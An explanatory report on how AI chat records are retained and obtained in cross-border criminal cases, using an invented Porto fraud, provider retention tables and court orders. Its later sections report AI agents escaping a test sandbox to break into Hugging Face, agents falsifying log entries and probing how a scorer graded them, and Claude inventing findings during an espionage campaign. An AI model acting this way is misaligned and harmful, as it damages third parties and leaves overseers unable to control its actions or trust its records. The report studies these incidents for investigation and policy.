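# Keeping AI Chat Records for Criminal Investigations Across Borders

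## What are AI interaction records, and what is the dispute about?

An AI interaction record is what a company stores about one use of its AI system, including the words the user typed, the answer, the account behind the request, and anything else the company's software logged. The company that runs the service and holds the records is the provider. Police want these records because people now use AI systems to plan crimes, write material for them and sometimes carry them out, and the provider may hold the only trace of who did it. Digital rights groups want providers to keep as little as possible because the same store holds everybody else's conversations. Over one billion people use AI chatbots each week, according to the programme of a panel for privacy professionals, IAPP's *The Battle Over Your Chatbot Logs* (2026). The dispute is harder to resolve because the police, the suspect and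 the provider are often in different countries with different rules on what a provider must hand over.

### A fraud in three countries

The examples here come from an invented case. In February, a bookkeeper at a furniture maker in Porto, Portugal, gets an email that appears to come from a timber supplier. The sender claims to have changed banks and asks for the next invoice to be paid into the new account. The bookkeeper pays €84,000. Five weeks later the real supplier asks for its money, and the furniture maker goes to the Portuguese police.

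The police notice a stray line under the signature, "Here is a firmer version that keeps the friendly tone", which looks like a chatbot's work. The email also came from a web address one letter away from the supplier's own. The registrar that sold the address tells the police that an AI agent filled in the form. An agent acts for its user, opening pages and sending messages as well as answering questions. This one belongs to a provider in California. Its user lives in Montreal, but nobody in Porto knows that yet.

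The provider's record of the fraudster's afternoon might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it holds | In the Porto case |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the user sends to the AI system, including files | A request to rewrite an old letter from the supplier, with the letter pasted in |
| Output | What the system returns | The finished email and the stray line |
| Account metadata | Name, email, payment details, IP addresses (the numbers that identify an internet connection), devices, times | A throwaway email address, a prepaid card, an IP address in Montreal |
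| Safety flag | A mark that the provider's software or staff put on a suspicious conversation | The label "possible impersonation", which no employee ever opened |
| Tool log | A list of the actions an agent took | The purchase of the false web address, the sending of the email |

The content of an AI interaction record is the prompt and the output. The distinction between content and metadata matters because the law usually protects content more strictly. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argued that prompts and outputs are both content under US law. For over twenty years, US courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end, and they have accepted search queries and form entries as the contents of that communication. A prompt is much like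 a search query or form entry, and the output conveys the substance of the exchange as much as the prompt does.

Account metadata is data about the use of an AI service, other than the content of the chats. European officials use "metadata" a little more broadly, to include subscriber details, IP addresses, traffic data and location data (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026, *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*).

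Flags and tool logs are hard to place in either category. The flag "possible impersonation" is only a few bytes long, but it reveals what the conversation was about. A tool log can expose far more. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarises a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups, in which one technologist warned that agents with access to email, workplace messaging or a browser may reach private messages, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials. Memory, which carries earlier conversations into later ones, can also expose more over time. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) describes memory and tool use as together turning a transcript into a long-running profile and a record of actions in the world.

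This information may not all be in one file. Abdalla reports that what a government can get depends on whether the company collected the data, kept them, and stored them in a way that links them to a particular user. The Californian provider might have the text of the false email without the user's name, or the name without the text.

### How a record reaches the police

Retention means keeping the records of all or many users for a set period, before the police suspect anyone. Preservation, often called quick freeze in Europe, means freezing the existing records of named accounts while police seek authority to obtain them. Preservation depends on timing, because a freeze in April saves nothing if the provider deleted the Montreal user's chats in March. A freeze that arrives in time keeps the chats even if the user then deletes them, as Christakis points out. OpenAI (2025) says in its policy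 on government requests, in force since 1 January 2026, that it will preserve data for 90 days on a valid request under US law, and for 90 more if the police ask again. It also warns that without such a request the records may be deleted in the normal course of business.

Freezing records does not let the police read them. For that they need a production order, which legally requires a provider to hand records over. A search warrant is the strictest common form. In the United States, a judge must find probable cause before issuing one, and the warrant must specify what the police may search. OpenAI's US company releases account details on a subpoena or court order, but conversations only on a warrant or its equivalent.

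Some records reach the police without an order because the provider itself decides to report a user, which is called a referral. Automated classifiers pick out alarming conversations, staff review the ones that escalate, and the company decides whether to report the user. Christakis examines the practice through a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, the shooting at Florida State University and an armed police call-out in Strasbourg, and objects that the criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. The Porto fraud was not referred because nobody opened the flag on it.

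The Portuguese police also cannot name an account to freeze. They could ask the provider which user received that stray line. This is a reverse search, a demand for the users who match a given prompt or other content. US investigators have already done something similar. A suspect in a child-safety case had shared ChatGPT prompts with an undercover agent in an anonymous chat, and the government obtained a warrant to OpenAI for the single account behind them. Pfefferkorn worries that a company able to find one account from a prompt can presumably list every account that entered it, even though OpenAI's policy asks officials to identify the account unambiguously.

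A match would still lead only to an account. Attribution (establishing which person or group is responsible for an act) requires more evidence, because somebody else may have used the laptop or stolen the login.

### Three decisions in one argument

People arguing about access to AI chats combine three separate decisions: what providers keep, who may obtain it, and under which country's law.

Providers now make many of the decisions about which records to keep, through their product settings and contracts. Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering. A provider's choice about storage can determine whether investigators can get records, before any judge considers the question. Pfefferkorn recounts how Google changed the way it stored location data and could no longer comply with geofence warrants, which are warrants for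 data on everyone whose phone was near a place at a given time. These had once made up over a quarter of all the US warrants Google received.

Access rules set how serious the crime must be, who must approve the request and what evidence police must already have. A country could require records to be stored for a year but let police open them only in murder cases. It could also require no storage and let police request whatever records exist. One of the main disputes is whether strict access rules can make up for broad storage requirements. Many EU governments think proportionality is best secured through the rules on police access, but the Meijers Committee, which Mildebrath and González Vidal cite, holds that safeguards on access cannot compensate for missing safeguards on the original storage.

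Another question is whose law applies. OpenAI serves most users through a US company and those living in the European Economic Area or Switzerland through an Irish one, and each company operates under its own country's law. If the provider in the Porto case does the same, the police have to deal with US law because the fraudster lives in Montreal. If the fraudster lived in Lyon, they would have to deal with Irish law. Neither is the law of the country where the money went missing. The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, the treaty procedure by which one state asks another to collect evidence for it. Data localization, a legal requirement to store data, or a copy of it, inside a country, is meant to avoid the need for foreign help.

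Mixing up these decisions leads to arguments that address the wrong problem. Members of the European Judicial Network, a network of practitioners who handle cross-border cases, complained in 2025 that content from abroad can take from several months to over a year to arrive and that some retention periods are as short as seven days, according to the Council of the European Union's *64th Plenary meeting of the European Judicial Network (EJN)* (2025). Longer retention would keep records available through the delay but would not shorten it. If a company deleted the data after a week, a faster procedure would not bring it back. The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, applicable from August 2026, lets authorities in one member state order data directly from a provider in another. It addresses the delay but not retention, a gap that police and prosecutors regret in Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic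 Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026).

### The telephone precedent

Governments and courts first fought over retention of telephone and internet traffic data. An EU directive of 2006 required communications companies to store such data, without content, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, and the EU has had no common rule since, according to the Council of the European Union's *Future Rules on Data Retention in the European Union* (2025). A list of calls is useful to police even without content, because it shows who spoke to whom, and the other caller's phone company may hold a matching entry. Account metadata from a chatbot shows that somebody was logged in at four in the afternoon, along with millions of others. Most of the evidence is in the content, which telephone companies did not routinely record but AI providers often store. That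 content can also be more personal than what people type into a search engine, by Abdalla's account, and the provider's own system wrote half of it. The old compromise of storing metadata but not content therefore works poorly for chatbots. In the Porto case, the metadata is no help until somebody finds the right account through the content or the tool log.

### The three positions

Police bodies and many governments want the law to set a minimum retention period. They argue that some crimes leave almost no trace except data, that whole classes of offender go unpunished without it, and that the same data can clear the innocent. The fullest statement of this position is the Council of the European Union's *Future rules on data retention in the European Union* (2025), the Danish presidency's summary of member states' views, published two months after a discussion paper of the same name. Most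 member states favour a retention period of one year, and never less than six months. They want the law to cover the broadest possible range of providers, with content "clearly excluded". The paper's examples range from cloud storage to food delivery and car manufacturers, but do not include AI chatbots. In a survey by Europol and Eurojust, 41% of EU judicial authorities had found, at least once in 2024, that data they wanted from a provider abroad was already gone. Another 43% had made no such request, so the share among those who had was about seven in ten. The survey covers online services in general, and the 41% includes authorities that had this problem only once. The European Commission planned to finish its own assessment of a new law in early 2026, but the results were still unpublished by July, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026).

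Digital rights groups want providers to store little and to hand over conversations only on a warrant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US group, compares a chat log to a handwritten diary, noting that people ask chatbots how to get abortion pills or leave an abusive partner. It argues that police and private litigants will eventually seek any large store of user data, so the surest protection is to hold less. For the data they do keep, it asks companies to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying with a demand, and publish the number of demands they receive. EDRi, a network of European groups, objects to retention as such and covers the subject in its *Mass surveillance of telecommunications Document Pool*. It considers the data companies already keep for business reasons, together with the e-Evidence Regulation, enough for effective policing.

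The middle position combines fast preservation, or "quick freeze", for everyone with longer storage only for flagged accounts. Its supporters reason that most users never interest the police, so the law should act on the few who do. This camp overlaps with the digital rights camp, because civil society groups and academics have repeatedly proposed quick freeze as a less intrusive alternative to general retention. The German government has proposed a mixture for telecommunications, with three months' storage of the IP addresses from which people connect and a freeze of up to three months for certain traffic and location data. Canada's Bill C-34 offers a model for storage tied to flagged material. Social media operators would keep content that incites violence or terrorism for one year after removing it, according to The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)*.

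EU governments accept quick freeze as a supplement but not as a replacement, because police can only send the request after they learn of the crime, and by then the data may be gone. In Porto, five weeks passed before anyone knew of the crime. The flag would have saved the record, since it marked the account on the day. But a classifier could miss a polite email about a change of bank, and if it had missed this one, police under the middle position would have had only whatever data the provider still held.

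## What do AI providers keep today, and for how long?

In the Porto case, five weeks passed before the furniture maker went to the police. Several of the largest AI companies promise to erase a deleted chat within 30 days. If the fraudster deleted the conversation that same afternoon, the provider would probably have erased it before anyone reported a crime. Otherwise the provider would still have it, because providers keep saved chats for months or years. Except where statutes require logging, the companies set these periods themselves and can change them.

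Providers publish their retention terms in several documents of different ages. OpenAI lists the periods for ChatGPT in a help page, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and repeats the main ones in its *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May, and its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), dated 24 August. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has one undated page for consumers, *How long do you store my data?*, and another for businesses, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Its current privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that records changes to companies' terms. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers the consumer versions of its Gemini chatbot. The privacy policy of DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese company, covers its own apps and websites.

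The figures for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are the least certain. Those for its chatbot Grok come from a consumer FAQ that xAI (2025) published in May 2025. The figure for businesses comes from May 2026 terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Content Deleted Within 30 Days*. xAI has since issued a new privacy policy, dated 11 October 2026 in ConductAtlas' *Right to access, correct, update or delete data* (2026). Its current business *Terms of Service* are in the name of SpaceXSI.

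The business interface, or API, is the connection through which other companies' software sends prompts to a model.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google (Gemini Apps) | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Until the user deletes them | As long as the account exists |
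| Deleted chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | No figure in the notice; up to 3 years if a reviewer has read them | Up to 30 days | No figure |
| Temporary chats | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days (business plans) | 72 hours | Up to 30 days | No figure |
| Business interface | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some stored data until the customer deletes them | Up to 30 days; at least 30 days for the newest models | Outside the notice | Up to 30 days after the session | Outside the policy for users of other companies' apps |
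| Flagged content | No fixed limit | Text up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |
| Account metadata | No fixed limit | No fixed limit | Some until the user deletes the account | No fixed limit | As long as the account exists |
| Date of terms | 18 May 2026 (US), 24 August 2026 (Europe) | Help pages undated; privacy policy 10 September 2026 | 27 March and 5 May 2026 | 12 May 2025 (consumers), 11 May 2026 (business) | 10 February 2026 |

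Providers keep most of these records for no more than 30 days and may delete a chat sooner, so police who send a preservation request on day 20 cannot count on the chat still being there. Anthropic keeps records from its newest models for at least 30 days.

None of the five companies commits to a single period for account metadata. OpenAI keeps this data, including the user's date of birth, for as long as it needs it. It may keep payment records for accounting, and it keeps a record of each request to erase personal data so that it can prove it complied. The police could therefore learn that a user had asked for erasure, but not what the company erased. ConductAtlas reports that in South Korea, Anthropic checks users' identity with their name, birth date and sex, and keeps these details until they delete the account. These details tie an account to a person far better than a throwaway email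 address does. The AI companies set fixed periods for keeping content and open-ended ones for metadata, which is nearly the reverse of the old EU directive on telephone data.

### Why one company keeps records for different periods

Companies keep saved chats because users want to return to them, sometimes months later, and because chatbots that draw on earlier conversations need them. For the same reasons, some files remain after a user deletes a chat. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation, for example, does not delete a file that ChatGPT saved separately in the user's library. If the Montreal fraudster had uploaded the supplier's old letter as a file, the letter might still be in the account after the chat was gone.

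Similarly, in its business interface, OpenAI distinguishes abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days, from application state, the data a feature needs to work. For agents built on the interface, application state lasts until the customer deletes it, so investigators who arrive after the abuse log has expired may still find some trace of what an agent did.

Providers also keep text for training, and for much longer. In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats. If they agree, it may keep the chats for five years; if they refuse, the existing 30-day rule still applies. The five-year period covers only chats that the user starts or resumes after agreeing, and Anthropic keeps them without the details that tie them to a person. Google's trained reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats to improve the service and catch violations of its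 rules. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps the reviewed copies for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Most of the five chatbots compared in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* train on consumer chats by default.

These long-lived copies are hard for users to remove and of limited use to police. A search might find the Porto email, since the text names the supplier, but it would not show which account the email came from. De-identified chats can still reveal who wrote them, because people type their own names, addresses and workplaces into chatbots.

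The third reason is abuse detection, for which a company keeps some users' text longer because of what they wrote. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy, and keeps the safety scores for up to seven years. So for as long as five years, the company may have a record that a conversation was scored as a violation but not the conversation itself. OpenAI may keep content or accounts that it has banned, and states no time limit. If Anthropic had been the provider in the Porto case, the flag could have kept the false email available for up to two years.

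Google keeps temporary chats for an unusually short time. It holds them for 72 hours so that Gemini can use the last 24 hours as context and Google can protect its users and recover from a system failure. OpenAI may hold a copy of a temporary chat for 30 days for safety purposes. The difference suggests that running a chatbot does not require keeping chats for 30 days, and that OpenAI's period is a policy choice about how far back a safety team should be able to look.

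### Zero data retention in practice

Some business customers negotiate to keep their prompts and outputs out of the abuse logs. OpenAI offers approved customers two ways to do this, Modified Abuse Monitoring and zero data retention. Zero data retention also turns off the setting that lets the interface save a response for later.

Zero-retention contracts have exceptions. Features such as file storage, batch jobs and agents may still store data, because they cannot work otherwise. OpenAI also keeps encrypted fragments of earlier processing on its own machines for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. Images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material go to manual review whatever the contract, since US law requires providers to report such material. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for specific models if it gives written notice and needs to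 investigate or prevent severe misuse. Its staff may then read what the classifiers flag.

In June 2026 Anthropic went further and withdrew the zero-retention option for a class of models that includes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It considered these models' abilities in areas such as cybersecurity risky enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks can be detected only across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. Each looks like an isolated failure, so a system that discards every request after answering cannot detect the series. Anthropic therefore keeps all prompts and outputs for these models for 30 days, including those of customers who had zero-retention contracts. Its staff cannot read them by default,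 and a log records each time a reviewer does.

Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published in September. Many had rules about who could see privileged or medical material, and adding another company that stored their data meant notifying clients and rewriting contracts. OpenAI had taken advantage of these objections in August, when *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across related requests while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic is developing a similar system that keeps the logs in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use zero retention with the Fable models but not with Mythos, according to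 Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

Under OpenAI's design, the company receives the category and severity of an alert but none of the text, so a police officer with a warrant to OpenAI would get little more than that. The bank or law firm would hold the conversation, and it may be a victim, a witness, the suspect's employer or a suspect itself. The effect on ordinary fraud is probably small, since AI companies grant these terms to approved business customers and not to someone with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card. The effect is greater for crimes that employees commit at work.

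Outsiders can rarely check whether a provider keeps its promises about data retention. In July 2026 a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was sending whole code repositories to the company's cloud storage. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports one test in which the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company replied that it never retained code from customers with zero-retention agreements, and Musk promised to delete everything users had uploaded. Axios noted that it remained unclear how long the company had stored the data and how customers could verify the deletion. A published retention period is therefore weaker evidence of what data exists than a search of the provider's systems, both for customers concerned about privacy and for investigators who are told that nothing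 is left.

### The New York Times order

A copyright case tested OpenAI's promise to delete chats. *The New York Times* sued the company in late 2023, alleging that it had trained its models on the newspaper's journalism without paying for it. On 13 May 2025 Ona T. Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the purpose was to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of users infringing copyright.

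The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and businesses using the API without a zero-retention agreement. It included chats that users had deleted and temporary chats that would normally expire. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, or ChatGPT Enterprise, whose exclusion the judge confirmed at a hearing on 27 May. Zero-retention traffic was also unaffected, because OpenAI had no logs of it to preserve.

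Many users learned of this only in June. VentureBeat quotes one user whose angry post, which said deleted chats were "actually not deleted", drew more than a million views. The software engineer Simon Willison predicted that paying customers might move to providers whose retention policies the order could not override.

OpenAI argued against the order in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), signed by its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. It said that the demand for all output data was far too broad and relied on speculation about what the chats might contain, and that indefinite storage broke industry norms and its own commitments to users. OpenAI asked the judge who issued the order to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Meanwhile, it complied, storing the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. The *Times*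 would not receive the data automatically.

The duty lasted four and a half months. In October 2025 the two sides agreed to end it as of 26 September, and the judge approved the agreement on 9 October. OpenAI could go back to deleting new chats on its usual schedule, but it had to keep most of what it had already saved. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reports that OpenAI also had to keep preserving data from accounts the newspaper had flagged, and that the newspaper could flag more. OpenAI says the remaining data dates from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats users deleted in the middle of that month were still within the 30-day deletion window when the order arrived.

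The agreement treated European data differently. OpenAI no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, including those it had already saved under the order. Until then, the American order had covered deleted chats from Europe as well as from the United States. When users asked whether this violated the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, OpenAI answered that it was complying because the law required it to, and that the demand did not meet its own privacy standards. This did not settle whether the order violated the GDPR, and the agreement removed the need for a ruling.

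The news organisations then asked for a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations, arguing that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case. Judge Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December, holding that de-identification and the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection. The district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the ruling in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so OpenAI still had those conversations because of its ordinary storage, not the preservation order.

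A court can override a deletion promise, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek all reserve the right to keep data longer for legal reasons. But the order against OpenAI could not recover chats the company had already erased, and it did not require the company to start logging zero-retention traffic. The same limits would apply in a murder investigation. The order came from a civil dispute over newspaper articles, in which no user was a suspect, yet its effect was close to general retention, even though no legislature had voted for it.

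### What no provider holds

Some AI use leaves no record with the company that built the model, or leaves one that is hard to connect with a user, so police who serve an order on that company may have chosen the wrong one. Many people use a model through another company's app. The model's provider may then have only an account for the app's developer and the prompts from all its users, while only the developer knows who those users are. OpenAI's privacy policies do not apply to content it processes for its API customers, and DeepSeek leaves the users of such apps to the developer's own policy. Cloud platforms can also hold the data. When a business uses Anthropic's newest models through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, the retained data stay with Amazon. An agent may also send data to outside tools, whose operators have their own retention policies.

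Where the law allows, xAI may keep the content of people who use Grok without logging in, but anonymously. The text would then have no name, email address or payment card attached.

The largest gap in providers' records is chats with models that run on the user's own computer. Some developers, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model answers. A user can download the weights and run the model with a free program, and the computer then produces each answer itself, even without an internet connection. *DeepSeek*, a guide from the security company Kaspersky, presents a local copy as a way to use the model privately. It also notes that DeepSeek stores the data it collects through its online service in China and sets no time limit on keeping it.

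When someone runs a model on their own computer, there is no account, no safety flag and no company that can be told to freeze records. If the program keeps a history, it is a file on the user's disk. Police can look for it only after they have found the suspect and seized the computer, so it can help prove a case but not find the culprit. Someone without a powerful computer can rent a server and run the model there. The hosting company will usually have the customer's payment details and IP addresses, but it has no routine reason to log the prompts.

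If the Montreal fraudster had worked this way, the police would have had no AI provider to ask. Their remaining leads would have been the registrar that sold the false web address, the company that carried the email and the bank that received the €84,000.

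## Can the records show who committed a crime?

The Porto fraudster used a company's service, so the provider in California has a record of the conversation, and the Portuguese police may obtain it before it expires. They still have to identify the person responsible. Attribution requires linking the harmful act to an AI output, the output to an account, the account to an internet connection or a payment, and that connection or payment to a person, then establishing what that person intended.

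| Link | What supports it | How it can fail | In the Porto case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act to output | The stored output, the tool log | The offender rewrote the text; the system described something that never happened | The false email matches a stored output, and the tool log lists the purchase of the web address |
| Output to account | The account identifier stored with the conversation | A stolen account, a reseller, an app with many users behind one account | One account with a throwaway email address |
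| Account to connection or payment | IP addresses, login times, card details | A masked connection, a prepaid or stolen card | An IP address in Montreal and a prepaid card |
| Connection to person | The internet company's customer records, seized devices, personal details in the chats | A shared home, office or login | The customer at the Montreal address, or anyone else who lives there |
| Person to intent | Prompts, their timing, instructions to an agent | Curiosity, fiction, a false explanation | A request to rewrite a real supplier's letter |

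Each link in the chain adds doubt. If the police were 90% sure of each of the five links, and the doubts were unrelated, they would be only 59% sure of the whole chain. Other evidence can bypass several links at once. For example, a bank camera that films somebody withdrawing the €84,000 connects a face to the crime without any help from the provider.

### From the crime to an account

Police investigating a fraudulent email written with AI can start by asking the provider whether it stored the same text. A fire or a stabbing leaves no such text, so the police usually need a suspect before they can look for chats. The undercover agent in the child-safety case had prompts to search for only because the suspect had shared them.

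The tool log is better evidence than the email because a second company holds a matching entry. If the provider's log and the registrar's sales record both show the false web address being bought at the same second, a coincidence is unlikely. The email's text is weaker evidence because thousands of people ask chatbots for polite business letters, and an offender can reword the chatbot's draft.

The provider's own software links each output to an account, but this shows only which account was in use, not who was using it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on abuse of Claude, describes a criminal market in stolen API keys, the codes that let software use an account without a password. A thief can resell a key or use it at the owner's expense. The key also hides the thief, because the provider's records put the thief's activity under the owner's name.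 Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking activist used only stolen keys during a month of attacks on European political parties, media and think tanks, and the attacks blended in with the owners' own traffic.

Resellers also make it hard to tell who wrote a conversation. They sell cheap access that often runs on stolen accounts, so one account may hold the conversations of many strangers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group offered discounted access to Claude, secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins to resell. Anthropic would have had no record of what those customers typed through the reseller, and their own accounts could hold records of other people's crimes.

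When someone has hijacked an account, police who trace the chat records to its owner find a victim. The owner may be a useful witness, because they can say which conversations were theirs and when the unfamiliar ones began. But the account name alone would not justify an arrest.

One person can also use several accounts, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. A search of the first account then gives the police an incomplete record. Providers' statistics have the same limit. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the number of people behind them could be smaller or larger.

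### From an account to a person

An IP address identifies a connection, and the police then need the internet company to tell them which customer was using it at the time. If the user masked the connection, the address belongs to an intermediary that may serve thousands of people. Even an unmasked home IP address narrows the search only to a household and its guests. Login times can help exclude people, such as a flatmate who was on a night shift. Device details can link the account to a particular laptop once the police have seized it.

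Chat content sometimes identifies people better than metadata does. Anthropic's September report describes a group in Changsha, China, that targeted about fifty organisations. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in the same province, and knew that one had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. The case study does not explain how Anthropic learned this, but a job interview is more likely to come up in prompts than in metadata such as IP addresses. People who use the same account for crime and everyday life may reveal who they are in their chats.

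In at least one prosecution, the provider's chat records first led the police to the offender. OpenAI contacted the FBI about a ChatGPT user in Palm Beach County, Florida, who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. According to TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026), local police identified the woman and found that the user, Darren Zhou, had been sending her anonymous messages, which gave them evidence from outside his ChatGPT account. They treated the chats as supporting the credibility of the threats. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 to charges of stalking and making electronic threats, and received eight years of probation.

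In a review summarised by TechSpot, *The Washington Post* found chatbot conversations cited in 12 public court cases over two years. The total includes civil suits, and much of the evidence investigators collect never becomes public. Twelve cases are too few to show how often chat records identify unknown offenders rather than only adding detail about known ones.

### From a person to a government

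In espionage cases the police or intelligence services also want to know whom the hacker worked for. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It banned the accounts involved over the next ten days. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labelled GTG-1002.

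Anthropic used the records to reconstruct how the group worked. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. A prosecutor would care most about those few minutes, because they show that somebody knew what was about to happen and agreed to it.

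The records were less reliable about what the group had stolen. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, including passwords that did not work. Investigators therefore cannot treat a claim of theft in a stored output as proof, and have to check it against the victim's systems. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible for the attack. It did not publish its evidence, or technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own networks, and it acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests,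 often several per second. Outsiders could not check either figure because they did not have the logs.

The attribution could still be correct despite this criticism. Anthropic may have had good reasons for it that it could not publish without helping the attackers. But readers had to take the company's word for it, which a court would not do.

Anthropic gave outsiders more information in September 2026, when it linked another campaign to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russian intelligence. It published an operator's online alias, the names of the malware and a description of the targets, and pointed to a July Microsoft report on the same method of theft. It still cautiously described the attribution as "consistent with" public reporting.

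Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a well-funded state, because few others had the staff. In the same report, Anthropic says sophistication is now an unreliable signal, since AI lets individuals do what once required a team. It is hard to tell, for example, whether the Changsha group worked for a state. Its members included undergraduates, and it collected military and policy material of the kind a state would want. It carried out its hands-on break-ins only against victims inside China. Knowing the names of two members does not establish whether a government employed them.

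### When an AI agent did it

An agent's log may include the reasoning text the model generated between its actions. In July 2026, investigators used this kind of record to reconstruct a break-in that no person had ordered.

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, with some safeguards off, in an environment intended to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. The agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and concluded the next day that it was probably connected to the attack. It then told Hugging Face, and made the link public on 21 July.

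The agents had used login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so the accounts belonged to people who had nothing to do with the attack. Inside OpenAI, many agents shared one credential for the service through which they escaped, and that credential alone could not distinguish one agent from another.

AI agents' own transcripts could show who committed a crime. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on an improvised message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. To test how complete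 the material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity.

METR also found evidence of motive in the transcripts, which recorded the agents' reasoning as they worked. Investigators of human crime seldom have such a record. According to METR, the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade their tests, and many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

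But most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, and none had exact times for individual actions. METR estimated the times, then checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. The false entries METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. An agent's log is weaker evidence if the agent can alter it, so investigators need a second copy that the agent cannot reach.

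Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied. One agent missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and a third failed to make clear that an action it was summarising was malicious and deceptive. Few police forces could afford a reconstruction on this scale, and a defence lawyer would have many questions about how it was done.

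METR identified the systems that attacked Hugging Face, but it did not identify, or try to identify, the person responsible. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only one specified weakness in their test targets. Some later took assignments from other agents, and one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. None of the transcripts METR described shows a person ordering the attack.

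Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. In a case like this, investigators would have to look at what OpenAI's employees knew and when. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, responders at OpenAI linked unusual network activity to a hacking test and to the agents' use of a message board, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over the software service behind the board. The company shut that installation down and resumed the tests on 7 July. The evidence for those decisions is in alerts, emails and incident tickets, which are not part of the agents' logs.

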